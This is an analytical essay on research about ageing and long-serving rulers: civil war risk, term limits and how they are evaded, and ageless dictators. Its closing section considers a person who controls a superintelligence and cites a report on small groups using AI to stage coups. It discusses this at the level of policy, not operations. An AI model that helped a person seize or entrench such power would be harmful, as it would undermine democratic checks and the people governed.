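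### Civil war under ageing dictators

To test their idea that opponents would rather wait for an old dictator to die than rebel, Magni Berton and Panel also studied 149 countries between 1946 and 2001, in which 171 civil conflicts broke out. They left out separatist conflicts because rebels seeking independence may not care much who rules the country they want to leave.

They expected age to matter only where opponents could do nothing but wait for the ruler to die. Military juntas and ruling parties can replace their leaders. When a king dies, his family keeps the throne, so his opponents gain little by waiting. That left what they called weakly institutionalized autocracies, a group that includes every civilian dictatorship that has an opposition party and is not a monarchy.

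In this group, each extra year of the ruler's age was associated with 3 to 5 per cent lower odds of civil war, depending on the model. That implies odds about 40 to 55 per cent lower for a ruler of 75 than for one of 60. The analysis controlled for how long the ruler had been in office, and the result held with country and year fixed effects. Age and tenure had a correlation of only 0.3 across leaders, which was low enough to separate them fairly well.

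Age had no detectable effect on the risk of conflict in democracies, military regimes or single-party regimes. In monarchies the risk appeared to rise with age, but that result rests on six conflicts, five of which broke out around a change of ruler. Tenure mattered only in some regimes. Each additional year in office was associated with odds of conflict about 6 per cent lower under military rulers, but had no clear effect in weakly institutionalized autocracies.

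The name of that group is a little misleading, because the group includes dictatorships with a token opposition and a powerful ruling party that may be able to replace its leader. If the theory is right, including these countries should make the effect of age look smaller than it is.

More seriously, waiting may only postpone the violence. In these autocracies, the odds of civil war were about five times higher in years when the leader changed. Some of this increase must come from rebellions that removed the leader, but some may come from opponents who acted once he had gone. If so, an ageing dictator's peaceful last decade could be followed by a war over the succession.

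Less danger at home might also explain why older personalist rulers start fewer disputes abroad. Magni Berton and Panel cite a 2011 book by Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans, who argue that leaders have a reason to start an international conflict when they expect their opponents to remove them by force. A dictator whose opponents have decided to wait has less reason to start one. This is compatible with the idea that security makes autocrats bolder, because a leader may fight either to save his job or because he knows he won't lose it.

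### Elected leaders and autocrats

There is little evidence that elected leaders become more warlike the longer they serve, and the best evidence on age favours the older candidate. The greater danger in a democracy seems to come just after the opposition wins. Licht told Binghamton University that voters who remove a government bring about real change, but at an increased risk of conflict. Since new leaders also become better known with time, this risk is a stronger reason for careful diplomacy in a new government's first months than for keeping the old one.

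The evidence supports a rise in the risk of disputes during an autocrat's first decade in power, but not a continuing rise after that. An autocrat who has ruled for about 22 years, as Putin had when he invaded Ukraine at 69, is about as likely to start a dispute as a new ruler, according to Valenzuela Correa and Smith's estimates. Age should, if anything, make a personalist ruler less likely to fight.

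## Term limits: the reasons for them and their results

Putin was still in power to order that invasion partly because he had got around a term limit. Russia's constitution let a president serve only two terms in a row, so in 2008 he became prime minister while his ally Dmitry Medvedev served as president, and four years later he returned to the presidency.

Most countries with a powerful president have term limits. Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins (2011), in *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits*, examined constitutions written since 1789 and found a term limit in more than 60 per cent of those that gave the head of state a fixed term. Some limits allow one term, some allow two, and others allow any number as long as they are not consecutive. The average time a ruler could legally stay in office rose from about four years in 1875 to nearly eight in 2006.

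### The case for a fixed date

The usual argument for term limits is that rulers govern worse the longer they stay in power. The evidence for this is weaker than supporters tend to assume, since many of the measured effects of tenure are small or disputed. Even if the average effect is small, limits could still be justified if a few long-serving rulers do enormous harm and nobody can tell in advance who they will be. A country with a limit gives up the later years of some good leaders to be rid of the bad ones.

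The argument also assumes that nothing else will reliably remove an entrenched ruler. Presidents get more press coverage than their challengers and may spend public money on their campaigns, and strong candidates may decide not to run against them. Ginsburg and colleagues cite an estimate that incumbency is worth about ten percentage points in elections to the US Congress, but add that most of this advantage seems to appear the first time a politician seeks re-election. If so, name recognition and press coverage won't make a president much harder to beat at his fifth election than at his second. The assumption is more convincing for rulers who can fill the courts and the election commission with loyalists.

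Finally, a date is easier to enforce than a judgement of merit. If a president had to leave once he started to govern badly, his supporters could deny that he had, but they can't deny that ten years have passed. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, point out that the Chinese government routinely violates the free speech clause of its constitution and has never amended it. Yet in 2018, five years before Xi Jinping's time as president was due to run out, it amended the constitution to remove the presidential term limit.

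A clear date also helps a ruler's opponents act together. Suppose each of ten party bosses would resist the president only if he expected at least six others to join, because a smaller group would end up in prison. If each has to judge for himself when the president has gone too far, one may decide after a crooked budget and another after a journalist's arrest, and seven of them may never be ready at the same time. If the president stays past a date in the constitution, all ten know that the others have seen the same thing. For this purpose, it hardly matters whether the date falls in year eight or year twelve.

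Limits may also make coups less tempting, whether or not rulers get worse with time. An ambitious minister who expects the top job to fall vacant in four years has a reason to wait. Maboudi, Nadi and Eisenstadt (2021), in *Render unto Caesar Just a Little Bit Longer*, give the example of China under Deng Xiaoping, where a limit of two five-year terms helped the leadership share power after Mao.

### Hamilton's objections

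Alexander Hamilton argued against presidential term limits in Federalist 72, one of the essays he and two others wrote in 1787 and 1788 to support the proposed US constitution. He thought a president who cannot be re-elected has less reason to behave well, because he will lose the job however well he does it. A greedy one will steal while he can, and an ambitious one may try to keep power by force. Hamilton also worried about former presidents "wandering among the people like discontented ghosts". Limits would also cost the country an experienced leader, perhaps in the middle of a war, and each new president would want to undo his predecessor's policies.

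That last worry has proved exaggerated in the United States, though Juan Perón influenced Argentine politics long after he first lost the presidency. The point about emergencies is harder to answer, because a war can begin just as a president is due to leave. But rulers who want to stay have an incentive to call themselves indispensable. Hamilton himself said that a president near the end of his time might use a war as an excuse to remain. He took this as an argument against limits, but it is at least as good an argument against letting the ruler decide what counts as an emergency.

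Researchers have tested the objection about incentives more than any other. They look for a final-term effect, a change in the conduct of a leader who cannot run again and so no longer answers to voters. Olson's theory of the bandit with a short time horizon predicts that such a leader will take more and invest less. Supporters of limits sometimes predict the opposite, that a president who has fought his last campaign will be free to do what is right.

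Smart and Sturm, in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability*, offer a less obvious reply to Hamilton. A politician whose aims differ from the voters' will hide them in his first term if he can look forward to many more terms. A limit makes re-election worth less to him, so he is more likely to act on his aims straight away, and voters can then remove him. In their model, a two-term limit can therefore leave voters better off, even though it weakens politicians' incentive to please them.

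### American governors in their last term

The best-known evidence comes from American states, where some governors can run again and others can't. Besley and Case (1995), in *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices*, studied governors from 1950 to 1986 and found that taxes and spending changed under a binding limit when the governor was a Democrat. They found that this created a cycle in taxes and spending in states with limits, and that the cycle lowered state income while the limit applied. This supported Hamilton's view. But when they repeated the analysis in 2003 with data up to the mid-1990s, the effect of limits had gradually disappeared, and they couldn't say why.

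Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011), in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, thought the effect was still there but hidden by a change in the limits. In the early postwar years, most governors with a binding limit were in their first term, because their states allowed only one. Nearly a third of the states later switched to a two-term limit, and eventually only Virginia kept a one-term limit. In 1955, therefore, a governor who couldn't run again was usually new to the job, but by 1995 such a governor had usually won re-election.

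In a simplified version of their model, half of all new governors are able. An able governor always gets good results if he works hard, and gets them 60 per cent of the time if he does not. Other governors never get good results. Able governors work hard only if they can run again, and voters re-elect only governors who got good results.

| Governor | Share who are able | Chance of good results |
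|---|---|---|
| First term, cannot run again | 50% | 30% |
| First term, can run again | 50% | 50% |
| Second term, cannot run again | 100% | 60% |
| Second term, can run again | 100% | 100% |

The limit lowers the second-term governor's score by 40 points. He still does better than a newcomer because voters have already removed the bad governors. A researcher who compares the third row (60) with the second (50) will therefore wrongly conclude that limits improve government.

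To separate the two effects, Alt and colleagues compared governors in the same term who could and could not run again, then compared governors in different terms who had the same eligibility to run. They used state and year fixed effects and a separate trend for each state. Among governors in the same term, those who could run again had faster economic growth and lower taxes, spending and borrowing costs. Second-term governors had the same advantages over first-term governors with the same eligibility. The two effects were of similar size, which would explain why the harm from term limits seemed to disappear once most governors with a binding limit were in their second term.

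So Hamilton was right about incentives, at least for governors, and perhaps about experience too. The advantage of second-term governors reflects both what they learned in office and voters' decision to keep them, and only the learning is a benefit of tenure. The study also uses low taxes and low spending as signs of good government, which a voter who wants better schools may not accept. Comparing first and second terms gives very little evidence about how governors would act in their twentieth year in office.

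### National leaders in their last term

Shi (2024), in *Electoral incentive dynamics, leaders' capability, and economic performance*, looked for a final-term effect among national leaders in 135 countries between 1960 and 2010. Shi measured ability by counting how many of seven kinds of public experience a leader had before taking office, such as serving as a minister, legislator, local governor or soldier. In democracies with binding limits, each additional kind of experience was associated with annual growth about 0.8 percentage points higher before the last term, but about 0.4 points higher during it.

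These effects are suspiciously large. A leader with five kinds of experience would add 2.4 points a year more than a leader with two, which is well above Jones and Olken's estimate for a leader one standard deviation better than average. Taken at face value, the estimates also imply that growth in a final term falls only under leaders with at least three kinds of experience. It rises slightly under the rest, though the figures are too imprecise to make much of the rise. If this is right, a final term harms growth mainly by wasting the ability of good leaders.

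Shi found no such effect in countries without elections. This fits the theory, because a dictator who doesn't answer to voters loses no incentive when his last term begins. But experience had no detectable benefit for growth in those countries at any point, so a last term had no detectable benefit to reduce.

### Corruption and public contracts

Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan studied corruption among Brazilian mayors, who can serve only two terms in a row. The federal government chose towns by lottery and audited their accounts, so Ferraz and Finan could measure theft without relying on local newspapers or prosecutors. In a 2011 paper, they reported that mayors who could run again misappropriated 27 per cent less money than mayors who couldn't.

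A second-term mayor in Brazil cannot run for re-election, but he has also had four more years to learn which officials will ignore wrongdoing. Corruption that comes from losing the chance of re-election is a reason against term limits, while corruption that comes from experience is a reason for them. Ferraz and Finan tried to allow for differences in experience and ability, and they attributed the gap between first- and second-term mayors to the lost chance of re-election. It is hard to be sure how much of the gap this explains, because almost every mayor who had served longer was also barred from running.

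The clearest evidence in favor of term limits comes from Italian towns. In a 2017 paper on public works contracts, Decio Coviello and Stefano Gagliarducci used a form of regression discontinuity, comparing towns where the mayor had barely won another term with towns where he had barely lost. Where the mayor stayed on, fewer firms bid, the town paid more, and the contract was more likely to go to a local firm or to one that had won before. Coviello and Gagliarducci suspect that mayors and contractors gradually learn to collude.

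An Italian mayor who has just won a second term usually can't run again either, so this comparison has the same weakness as the Brazilian one. But Coviello and Gagliarducci also used the introduction of Italy's two-term limit in 1993, which didn't count terms already served and so let some mayors stay for an extra term. This allowed them to compare mayors who were all in their last term but had served for different lengths of time, and longer service again went with worse contracts.

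These findings differ partly because the studies measure different things. Over eight years, a governor may get better at managing a budget while a mayor gets better at steering contracts to his friends. A term limit also both shortens tenure and creates a last term. If everybody serves as long as the law allows, every term is a last term under a one-term limit, half are under a two-term limit, and only a fifth are under a five-term limit. A longer limit therefore reduces the final-term effect but gives the ruler more time to corrupt the people around him. Nobody has shown which limit balances these effects best, and the answer probably depends on how strong a country's courts and auditors are.

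### How rulers get round limits

All the evidence above comes from places where leaders mostly obey the rules. Maboudi and colleagues report that countries with a strict term limit score 6 on average on the Polity scale of democracy, while countries with no limit score about −3. This is weak evidence that limits protect democracy, because democracies are more willing to adopt them and the Polity scale partly depends on whether a country has them.

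Ginsburg and colleagues count 352 leaders who have reached the end of their permitted time since 1875. Of these, 89 tried to stay longer and 71 succeeded. Leaders who had taken office in a democracy overstayed less often (15 of 160, or 9 per cent) than those who had taken office in an autocracy (56 of 192, or 29 per cent).

Ginsburg and colleagues suggest thinking of a term limit as a default rule, which a ruler can overcome with enough support. If changing the constitution takes two-thirds of the vote in a referendum, a president supported by 62 per cent of voters would win an election but has to leave, while one with 70 per cent can change the rule and stay. If incumbency adds ten points, the first president would still have 52 per cent without it, so the rule does more than offset the incumbent's advantage. In a dictatorship, the ruler may control the referendum.

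Leaders who stayed past their term limits by amending the constitution typically gained about four years, those who replaced it gained six, and those who suspended it gained ten. More than a quarter of all leaders who overstayed eventually lost power by irregular means such as a coup, compared with about 8 per cent of leaders who left on time. Overstaying may provoke coups, but autocrats are more likely to overstay and would face more coups anyway.

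Versteeg and colleagues followed presidents in 106 countries whose terms were due to end between 2000 and August 2018. About a third of those who reached the end of their term tried to stay in power, though none did so by simply ignoring the constitution. Excluding the strongest democracies, the share who tried was about half.

| Method | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 60% |
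| Asking the courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 83% |
| Handing over to a successor the ruler hopes to control | 6 | 33% |
| Adopting a new constitution and restarting the count | 5 | 100% |
| Delaying the election | 3 | 100% |

Most of the failed amendments were defeated by widespread popular resistance, which supports the idea that a clear limit helps opponents to act together. In Burkina Faso, crowds set fire to the parliament in 2014 to stop it from voting on the president's plan, and he fled the country. Unions, churches and opposition parties can organise against an amendment because it is proposed publicly, whereas a court ruling may come before they have had time to organise.

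The other methods look safer in the table than they probably are, both because the numbers are small and because a president usually asks the judges for help once he knows how they will rule. Courts played some part in 30 per cent of the successful attempts. Only Colombia's Constitutional Court stopped a president, when it refused to let Álvaro Uribe seek a third term in 2010.

The political scientist Alexander Baturo found in a 2014 book that presidents were more likely to get round a limit if they controlled their party, the legislature and the courts, or if the office brought in a lot of money. Limits therefore tend to fail where rulers are already entrenched and the case for limits is strongest. A limit can still help if it removes a president before he gains that much control.

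Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, propose making term limits easier to obey by letting a president come back after somebody else has served a term. They argue that a president is more likely to leave under such a rule, and that his opponents can use the time to grow stronger. Putin left the presidency under a rule like this but kept control while he was out of office. Of the six presidents in the table above who tried to keep control this way, four failed.

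### Whether changing the constitution adds ten years

Using data on leaders from 1875 to 2015, Maboudi and colleagues estimate that authoritarian rulers who change the constitution more than once stay in office ten years longer on average, while democratic leaders who do so stay four years longer. Leaders who removed a term limit had about a 42 per cent lower risk of losing office.

The ten-year figure almost certainly exaggerates the effect, because rulers who fall early have little time to change the constitution. Suppose every ruler has a 20 per cent chance of losing office each year whatever he does, and everyone who survives five years removes the term limit. Rulers who remove it would last an average of ten years from taking power, and the others about two and a half. In the data, rulers who removed limits lasted about ten years, and those who changed the constitution without removing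 them lasted about two. A gap of that size could therefore appear even if removing the limit had no effect.

The survival model that Maboudi and colleagues used doesn't solve this problem, because it treats a change to the constitution as a fixed trait of the ruler, as if he had made it on his first day. A better test would count a ruler as having changed the constitution only from the day he did so, and compare his risk after that day with that of other rulers who had served equally long.

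The results also vary by type of autocracy. Rulers who altered term limits had less than half the usual risk of losing office in party regimes, but almost three times the usual risk in military ones. For personalist rulers there was no detectable difference, perhaps because a ruler with that much control can stay in office without a constitutional right to do so.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Recent rulers have used much the same methods. In July 2025, El Salvador's legislature abolished the limit on presidential re-election and lengthened the term from five years to six. President Nayib Bukele had already won a second consecutive term, which the constitution appeared to forbid, after judges appointed by his allies ruled that he could run. He was 44 then, so he could stay in power for decades.

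Togo replaced its presidential system with a parliamentary one. In May 2025 Faure Gnassingbé, president since 2005, moved to a new post at the head of the government, which has most of the power and no term limit. Ouattara's fourth term in Ivory Coast rests on the argument that a new constitution in 2016 restarted the count of his terms. Zimbabwe's plan to keep Mnangagwa in office would lengthen the term without changing the number of terms allowed.

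Even the American limit is now debated. *The Twice and Future President* (Mulholland, 2025) describes how the Trump Organization began selling "Trump 2028" merchandise while Donald Trump suggested he was open to a third term. The Twenty-Second Amendment forbids anyone to be *elected* president more than twice, and some lawyers have argued that a former president could return by becoming vice president and then succeeding to the office. Changing the amendment would be very difficult because three-quarters of the states would have to approve.

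### Age limits

An age limit is also clear and easy to check, but it does much less to shorten tenure. A limit of 75 would have allowed Obiang, who seized power at 37, to rule for 38 years. It would also exclude some able people, since mental decline varies widely between people. Evidence from close elections also suggests that the older candidate is often the safer choice where war is concerned. In countries without elections, an age limit might lengthen some reigns by stopping a ruling party from choosing an old man because he won't last long.

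Rulers can remove age limits in the same way as term limits. Uganda abolished its two-term limit in 2005 but still required presidential candidates to be under 75. That rule would have barred Yoweri Museveni, president since 1986, from the 2021 election, but parliament removed it, and he ran and won.

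## A ruler who does not age

Some rulers hope that medicine will stop them from ageing. On 3 September 2025, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both 72, were walking to a military parade in Beijing with Kim Jong Un when a live microphone picked up part of their conversation. *Hot mic picks up Putin and Xi discussing organ transplants and immortality* (2025), a Reuters report published in the Oman Observer, quoted Putin's interpreter as saying in Chinese that doctors could keep transplanting human organs and that people could "even achieve immortality". Xi replied that some people expect humans to live to 150 this century. Putin also said that longer lives would have "social, political, and economic consequences", according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Stopping the clock* (2025).

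Pattillo (2025) reported that longevity scientists doubt that replacing organs could let anyone live forever. Ageing affects the whole body (Semafor, *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment*, 2025), so a ruler with a new liver would still have an old brain.

But suppose some treatment did work, and one autocrat got it. He takes power at 45, and his body and mind stay 45. He has no AI to help him, and everyone around him ages as usual. He can still die in a plane crash, in a coup, or from illnesses that kill people in their forties. A man of 45 in a rich country has roughly a 0.3 per cent chance of dying within a year. If that risk never rose, he would live for about another 330 years on average.

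### Mental decline and the time horizon

A ruler who stayed 45 would avoid almost all mental decline. In the German tests, literacy and numeracy peaked in the forties, so he would stay close to his best, and dementia is very rare at that age. He could still be ill, as Kennedy was in his forties, or indecisive, as the Shah was at 33.

Nobody knows what 200 years of memories would do to a healthy brain. Anders Sandberg, who studies future technologies, said that people might eventually start forgetting things to make room, but that even people with extraordinary memories of their own lives don't seem to run out of space (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*).

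The effect of agelessness on a ruler's time horizon depends on how secure he is. The table shows how many more years in office an ageless ruler and an ordinary ruler of 75 can each expect. The ordinary ruler's risk of death has doubled every eight years since he was 45.

| Yearly risk of losing power, apart from natural death or accident | Ordinary ruler aged 75 | Ruler who stays 45 |
|---|---|---|
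| 10% | 6 years | 9 years |
| 2% | 10 years | 43 years |
| 0.5% | 11 years | 125 years |

The top row is close to the average for Africa and the Near East, and in that row the treatment adds only about three years. It makes a large difference only to rulers who are already hard to remove. If a treated ruler also becomes more secure over time, his time horizon will lengthen during his tenure, whereas an ordinary ruler's shortens in old age.

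Olson would expect a ruler who does not age to look after whatever he taxes, and never to reach the final years when plunder would bring in more. But at a discount rate of 3 per cent, a payment due in a hundred years is worth only 5 per cent of its face value, even to a ruler who is certain to collect it. And if growth strengthens a ruler's opponents, as Robinson argued, a ruler with a century ahead of him has more to lose from growth.

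Jong-A-Pin and Mierau found that economic growth falls as dictators age. This would not apply to a ruler who does not age, because the ruler's time horizon would not shorten and their mind would not decline.

### Entrenchment, advice and fixed beliefs

A ruler who does not age can still entrench himself by filling posts with loyalists and taking control of the police, and he can credibly promise his supporters decades of rewards. Good Authority describes how most autocrats resist naming a successor because the chosen man could build a following and remove them early. An ageless ruler avoids this problem because he has little need to name one.

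In the model of Melnick and colleagues, though, entrenchment eventually levels off. A supporter's risk of dismissal falls towards zero as the ruler finishes replacing the people he dislikes. In the earlier example, it is about 0.02 per cent after thirty years. By then the ruler has almost nothing left to learn about his supporters, so the model gives no reason to expect his conduct to be worse in year 300 than in year 30.

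But his supporters still grow old. If one in thirty retires each year and he turns out to dislike half of the newcomers, he would never finish sorting them, and his coalition would stay roughly as it was in his eleventh year. If everyone could get the treatment, the same generals and ministers could keep their posts for centuries.

Staying young also has a disadvantage for him, because opponents seem less willing to rebel against an old dictator. In the autocracies where Magni Berton and Panel found this effect, their estimates imply that the odds of civil war are two and a half to five times as high under a ruler of 45 as under one of 75 with the same tenure. An ageless ruler would never get that protection. His opponents would have even less reason to wait than those of an ordinary 45-year-old ruler, who will at least be old in thirty years. Ambitious colleagues would also have less reason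 to wait, and Sandberg thinks most dictators fall to the people around them, who may get tired of waiting for their turn.

Theories of advice disagree about what would happen next. Egorov and Sonin argue that a dictator with more to lose chooses advisers more for loyalty and less for competence, and a ruler who could have another century in power has a great deal to lose. In their worked example, however, the best adviser for the dictator to choose was only slightly less accurate when the stakes were much higher.

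Zakharov's theory implies that a ruler who does not age could appoint better officials without taking a greater risk. Able officials are less loyal because they can hope to work for the next ruler. If the next ruler may not arrive for fifty years, they have less to hope for and more reason to commit themselves to the present one. Ministers would still hide bad news from a ruler who frightens them, since they do this whatever the ruler's age.

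The problem of fixed beliefs would also partly remain. An ageless ruler would avoid the loss of openness to new experience that comes with old age, but his ideas would still go out of date as the world changed. Henderson and colleagues made this argument about chief executives. Over a century or more, the gap between his ideas and the world could become enormous, however sharp his mind.

Overconfidence might be less of a danger than it seems. A ruler who takes one big gamble every ten years, each with a 10 per cent chance of removing him from power, has only a 12 per cent chance of still ruling after 200 years. Ageless rulers who last that long will mostly be those who gamble rarely. This selection effect is not evidence of how they treat people who can't threaten them.

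### From ten years to a thousand

Melnick and colleagues' results show how little existing data can tell us about very long rule. They estimated a coefficient of −0.018 on the natural logarithm of tenure for freedom of assembly, which they measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The change since the first year is therefore:

change in freedom of assembly = −0.018 × ln(years in office)

By the tenth year, freedom of assembly is about 0.04 lower. The table extends this curve and adds two others that pass through the same points in years one and ten. One is a straight line, and the other levels off, completing half of its remaining change every three years.

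| Year in office | Logarithmic curve | Straight line | Curve that levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| 40 | −0.07 | −0.18 | −0.05 |
| 100 | −0.08 | −0.46 | −0.05 |
| 1,000 | −0.12 | −4.60 | −0.05 |

The straight line eventually gives impossible scores, since even a country that started with a perfect score would reach zero after about 220 years. On the logarithmic curve, the fall over a thousand years of one ruler is less than half the 0.27 fall that goes with a change from a fairly large winning coalition to a fairly small one. The margin of error in the coefficient matters much less than the choice of curve, since it only gives the thousand-year fall a range of 0.07 to 0.18.

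The data can't show which curve is right for a thousand years, because they cover only half a century and include only a handful of leaders who lasted forty years. Those few were also unusual, or they would have lost power sooner. The logarithm conveniently describes a change that slows down, but nobody has found a reason why the change between years 100 and 1,000 should equal the change between years 1 and 10. The theory behind the study gives more support to the curve that levels off.

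Even within the first ten years, part of the −0.018 may come from leaders growing old, because the regressions don't include the leader's age. That part wouldn't apply to an ageless ruler, and nobody knows how large it is.

Extrapolating the effect on economic growth gives equally strange results. Papaioannou and van Zanden estimate that annual growth is 0.13 percentage points lower for each year a ruler has been in office, which implies that it would be 13 points lower after a century. A country that started at their sample's average growth rate would by then have an economy that halved about every six years. Presumably, the ruler would fall or the economy would have little left to lose well before then.

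### How long he would last

A ruler who doesn't age can still lose power. Suppose his chance of losing it is 2 per cent a year from all causes, including accidents and illness. Then:

chance of still ruling after *n* years = 0.98ⁿ

Half of such rulers would be gone after 34 years. Fewer than 2 per cent would last 200 years, and about two in a billion would last a thousand. Even an ageless man with no enemies, whose yearly risk of death stayed at that of an ordinary 45-year-old, would have a 5 per cent chance of living another thousand years.

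Sandberg tried to estimate the effect from records of political leaders. He modelled how their risk of losing power changes with age, then removed the effect of ageing. For authoritarian rulers, the risk is high at first, falls as they get rid of their rivals, and later rises slowly, partly because of age. Without ageing, they would stay in power about four years longer than the average of around twelve. Sandberg concluded that dictatorships wouldn't change much.

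The rulers who matter most may last far longer than that average. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 ageless rulers have a 2 per cent yearly risk of losing power and the other 20 have a risk of 0.5 per cent. The 20 secure rulers raise the average reign only from 50 years to 53. But after 500 years, one or two rulers will probably still be in power, almost certainly from those 20.

An interview in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) describes research on personalist rulers who have been in office for twenty years, as Putin had. Many personalist rulers fall early, but those who last this long mostly leave office by dying. Ageing may therefore be the biggest threat to an established dictator, though it matters little to the average one, who seldom lasts long enough for it to remove him.

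The economist Bryan Caplan told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, in 2018 that Stalin had a programme to make himself immortal, and that if it had worked, there was an 80 per cent chance he would still be in power. Stalin died in 1953, so Caplan's figure implies a yearly risk of losing power of about 0.34 per cent. That is hardly more than the ordinary risk of dying at 45, and it means that coups, wars or revolutions would have had very little chance of removing him in any given year.

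When Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, raised Sandberg's result, Caplan replied that truly totalitarian rulers are different. He said that of the regimes he had named, only Pol Pot's in Cambodia ended before its leader's death, after Vietnam invaded, and Cambodia had no nuclear weapons. He was counting Nazi Germany as support for his argument, though Hitler killed himself because he had lost the war. Of Caplan's four main examples, two ended in military defeat, and only Stalin and Mao died securely in power. Two cases are too few to support a figure as precise as 80 per cent, but they do make it unwise to apply Sandberg's average to someone like Stalin.

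### Whether death limits tyranny

Many people take some comfort in knowing that every tyrant dies. In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) made tyrants' mortality part of his argument about whether totalitarian rule could last. In a summary for Econlib (2005), he noted that the Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao's. Caplan concluded that the most dangerous technologies would be those that help solve the problem of succession. A treatment for ageing would do this by making succession unnecessary.

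Wiblin put a similar argument to Sandberg. When a ruler dies, people compete for power and the outcome is uncertain, which gives a very bad government some chance of becoming a better one. If Kim Jong Un could live indefinitely, North Korea might never get that chance.

The main reply is that an autocrat's death rarely brings down his regime. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor found that when an autocrat died in office, the regime was still in place at the end of the following year in 87 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent after other kinds of exit, according to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016). Even personalist regimes survive the ruler's death in about 80 per cent of cases, according to the Meduza interview. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor's essay *When Dictators Die* warned democrats not to expect much from the old age of the world's autocrats, 11 of whom were then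 69 or older.

We can't tell from these numbers what an ageless ruler would change. The other exits include coups and uprisings, many of them organised to destroy the regime. In this thought experiment, the alternative to a ruler's death is another year of the same ruler. If a well-established regime has a 5 per cent chance of ending in an ordinary year, a 13 per cent chance after a death is a considerable increase.

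A regime can also survive and become much less cruel. The Soviet Communist Party stayed in power for 38 years after Stalin died, so his death would count as a case of stability. Yet Caplan says that within weeks the party adopted policies that Stalin would have shot people for suggesting. A test of whether death limits tyranny should therefore measure how the next ruler behaves as well as whether the party survives.

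There are two reasons to expect the successor of an exceptionally brutal ruler to be milder. First, if rulers vary a lot, the man who follows one of the worst will usually be closer to the average by chance alone. Second, a participant in a discussion in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism* suggests that a founding dictator gets rid of everyone ruthless enough to challenge him, so only milder men are left when he dies. North Korea may be an exception because its rulers could raise their own sons for the job.

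An unusually good autocrat's successor will probably be worse, so Singapore might have benefited if Lee Kuan Yew had never aged. But if Rizio and Skali are right that harmful autocrats are more common than chance would predict and good ones aren't, ageless autocrats would do the world as a whole more harm than good.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill calls death a "natural brake" on any set of values or structure of power. People who want to control the future have always died, and they could neither fully determine what the next generation would believe nor build institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes. MacAskill mainly has AI in mind, but he thinks biological immortality could have a similar effect, because the same people could hold power with the same basic values far into the future.

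The economist Robin Hanson (2022) had already objected to an earlier version of this argument in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He thinks immortality is far from enough to keep values stable or to let anyone take over the world. Many immortals could compete with each other without any of them winning. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change, and people also change their values during their lives.

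His point about competition is good, and the removal-rate example supports it, since a ruler with rivals needs extraordinary luck to last for centuries. The comparison with nations is weaker, because a nation changes its values partly as its citizens die and younger people replace them, which would not happen to an ageless ruler. Changes in individuals' views are better evidence. Most people keep much the same politics throughout adult life, but even a small yearly chance of a change of heart adds up over a long reign. If a ruler had a 2 per cent chance each year of abandoning one of his central policies, he would have an 87 per cent chance of doing so within a century, though he might replace it with something worse.

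If a ruler's subjects age and he doesn't, he will one day govern people whose great-grandparents were children when he took power. They may share few of his beliefs, which could make him easier to overthrow. If everyone stopped ageing, this pressure would weaken as well.

None of this shows that people should leave ageing untreated so that dictators die. *Increased Longevity and Immortal Dictators* argues that ageing kills far more ordinary people than tyrants, including the people who live under them, and that a tyrant's death may not end the tyranny. Sandberg estimates that age-related conditions kill about 100,000 people a day. He would use term limits to deal with powerful people who never retire, and suggests that nobody should hold the same job for more than a century.

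Term limits would have to work many more times if rulers did not age. In Ginsburg and colleagues' data, about 9 per cent of leaders who took office in a democracy and reached the end of their permitted time overstayed. If a country's leaders all served eight years and each had that chance of overstaying, the probability that 25 in a row would leave on time would also be about 9 per cent. At present, a president who gets round the limit will grow old and die within a few decades. If he did not age, somebody would have to remove him.

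## Whether the evidence applies to a person who controls superintelligence

A ruler who never aged would still need guards, generals and ministers, some of whom could remove him, but a person who controlled a superintelligence might need nobody. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly all mental tasks, and its controller is a person, or one of a few, whose instructions it follows. Nobody controls one yet. In a report on how a small group could use AI to stage a coup, Forethought names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely to do it, and thinks it could happen even in established democracies.

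The research on long-serving rulers seems to suggest that a controller would get worse with time. That argument needs three premises:

1. Rulers govern worse the longer they hold power.
2. The causes do not depend on the ruler growing old or needing human supporters.
3. Controlling a superintelligence leaves those causes in place.

If all three are true, a controller who kept power indefinitely would govern worse and worse.

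### Which causes would remain

The first premise has only modest support. The measured effects on repression are small and come mostly in the early years, and studies of economic growth have conflicting results. No study shows a decline that continues for centuries.

Most of the proposed causes also work through the ruler's age or through other people:

| Proposed cause | Needs an ageing ruler | Needs human supporters | Under a controller |
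|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking time horizon | Mostly | No | Gone if the AI can stop ageing |
| Failing health | Mostly | No | Gone if the AI can cure him |
| Entrenchment | No | Yes | Complete from the start |
| Frightened or less able advisers | No | Yes | Gone if the AI is able and honest |
| Outdated ideas | No | No | Smaller if he listens to the AI |
| Overconfidence and changes of character | No | No | Unknown |

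The last two causes could still apply to a ruler who did not age and had no human supporters. But the evidence for them is the weakest, and comes from studies of chief executives, laboratory experiments on students and biographies of a few politicians. So the argument mostly fails as it stands.

A controller might still govern badly. In Melnick and colleagues' data, the size of the winning coalition mattered much more than tenure. If long tenure does harm mainly by freeing rulers from the people they once had to please, a controller would begin with the freedom that Stroessner took thirteen years to acquire. His conduct could then be very bad from the first day, even if it never got worse.

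### What happens when nobody's loyalty matters

Ordinary rulers repress people partly because they fear them, and provide schools and roads partly because they need their supporters' loyalty and everyone's taxes. A controller whose AI did the work of soldiers, officials and farmers would have neither that reason to repress people nor that reason to provide for them.

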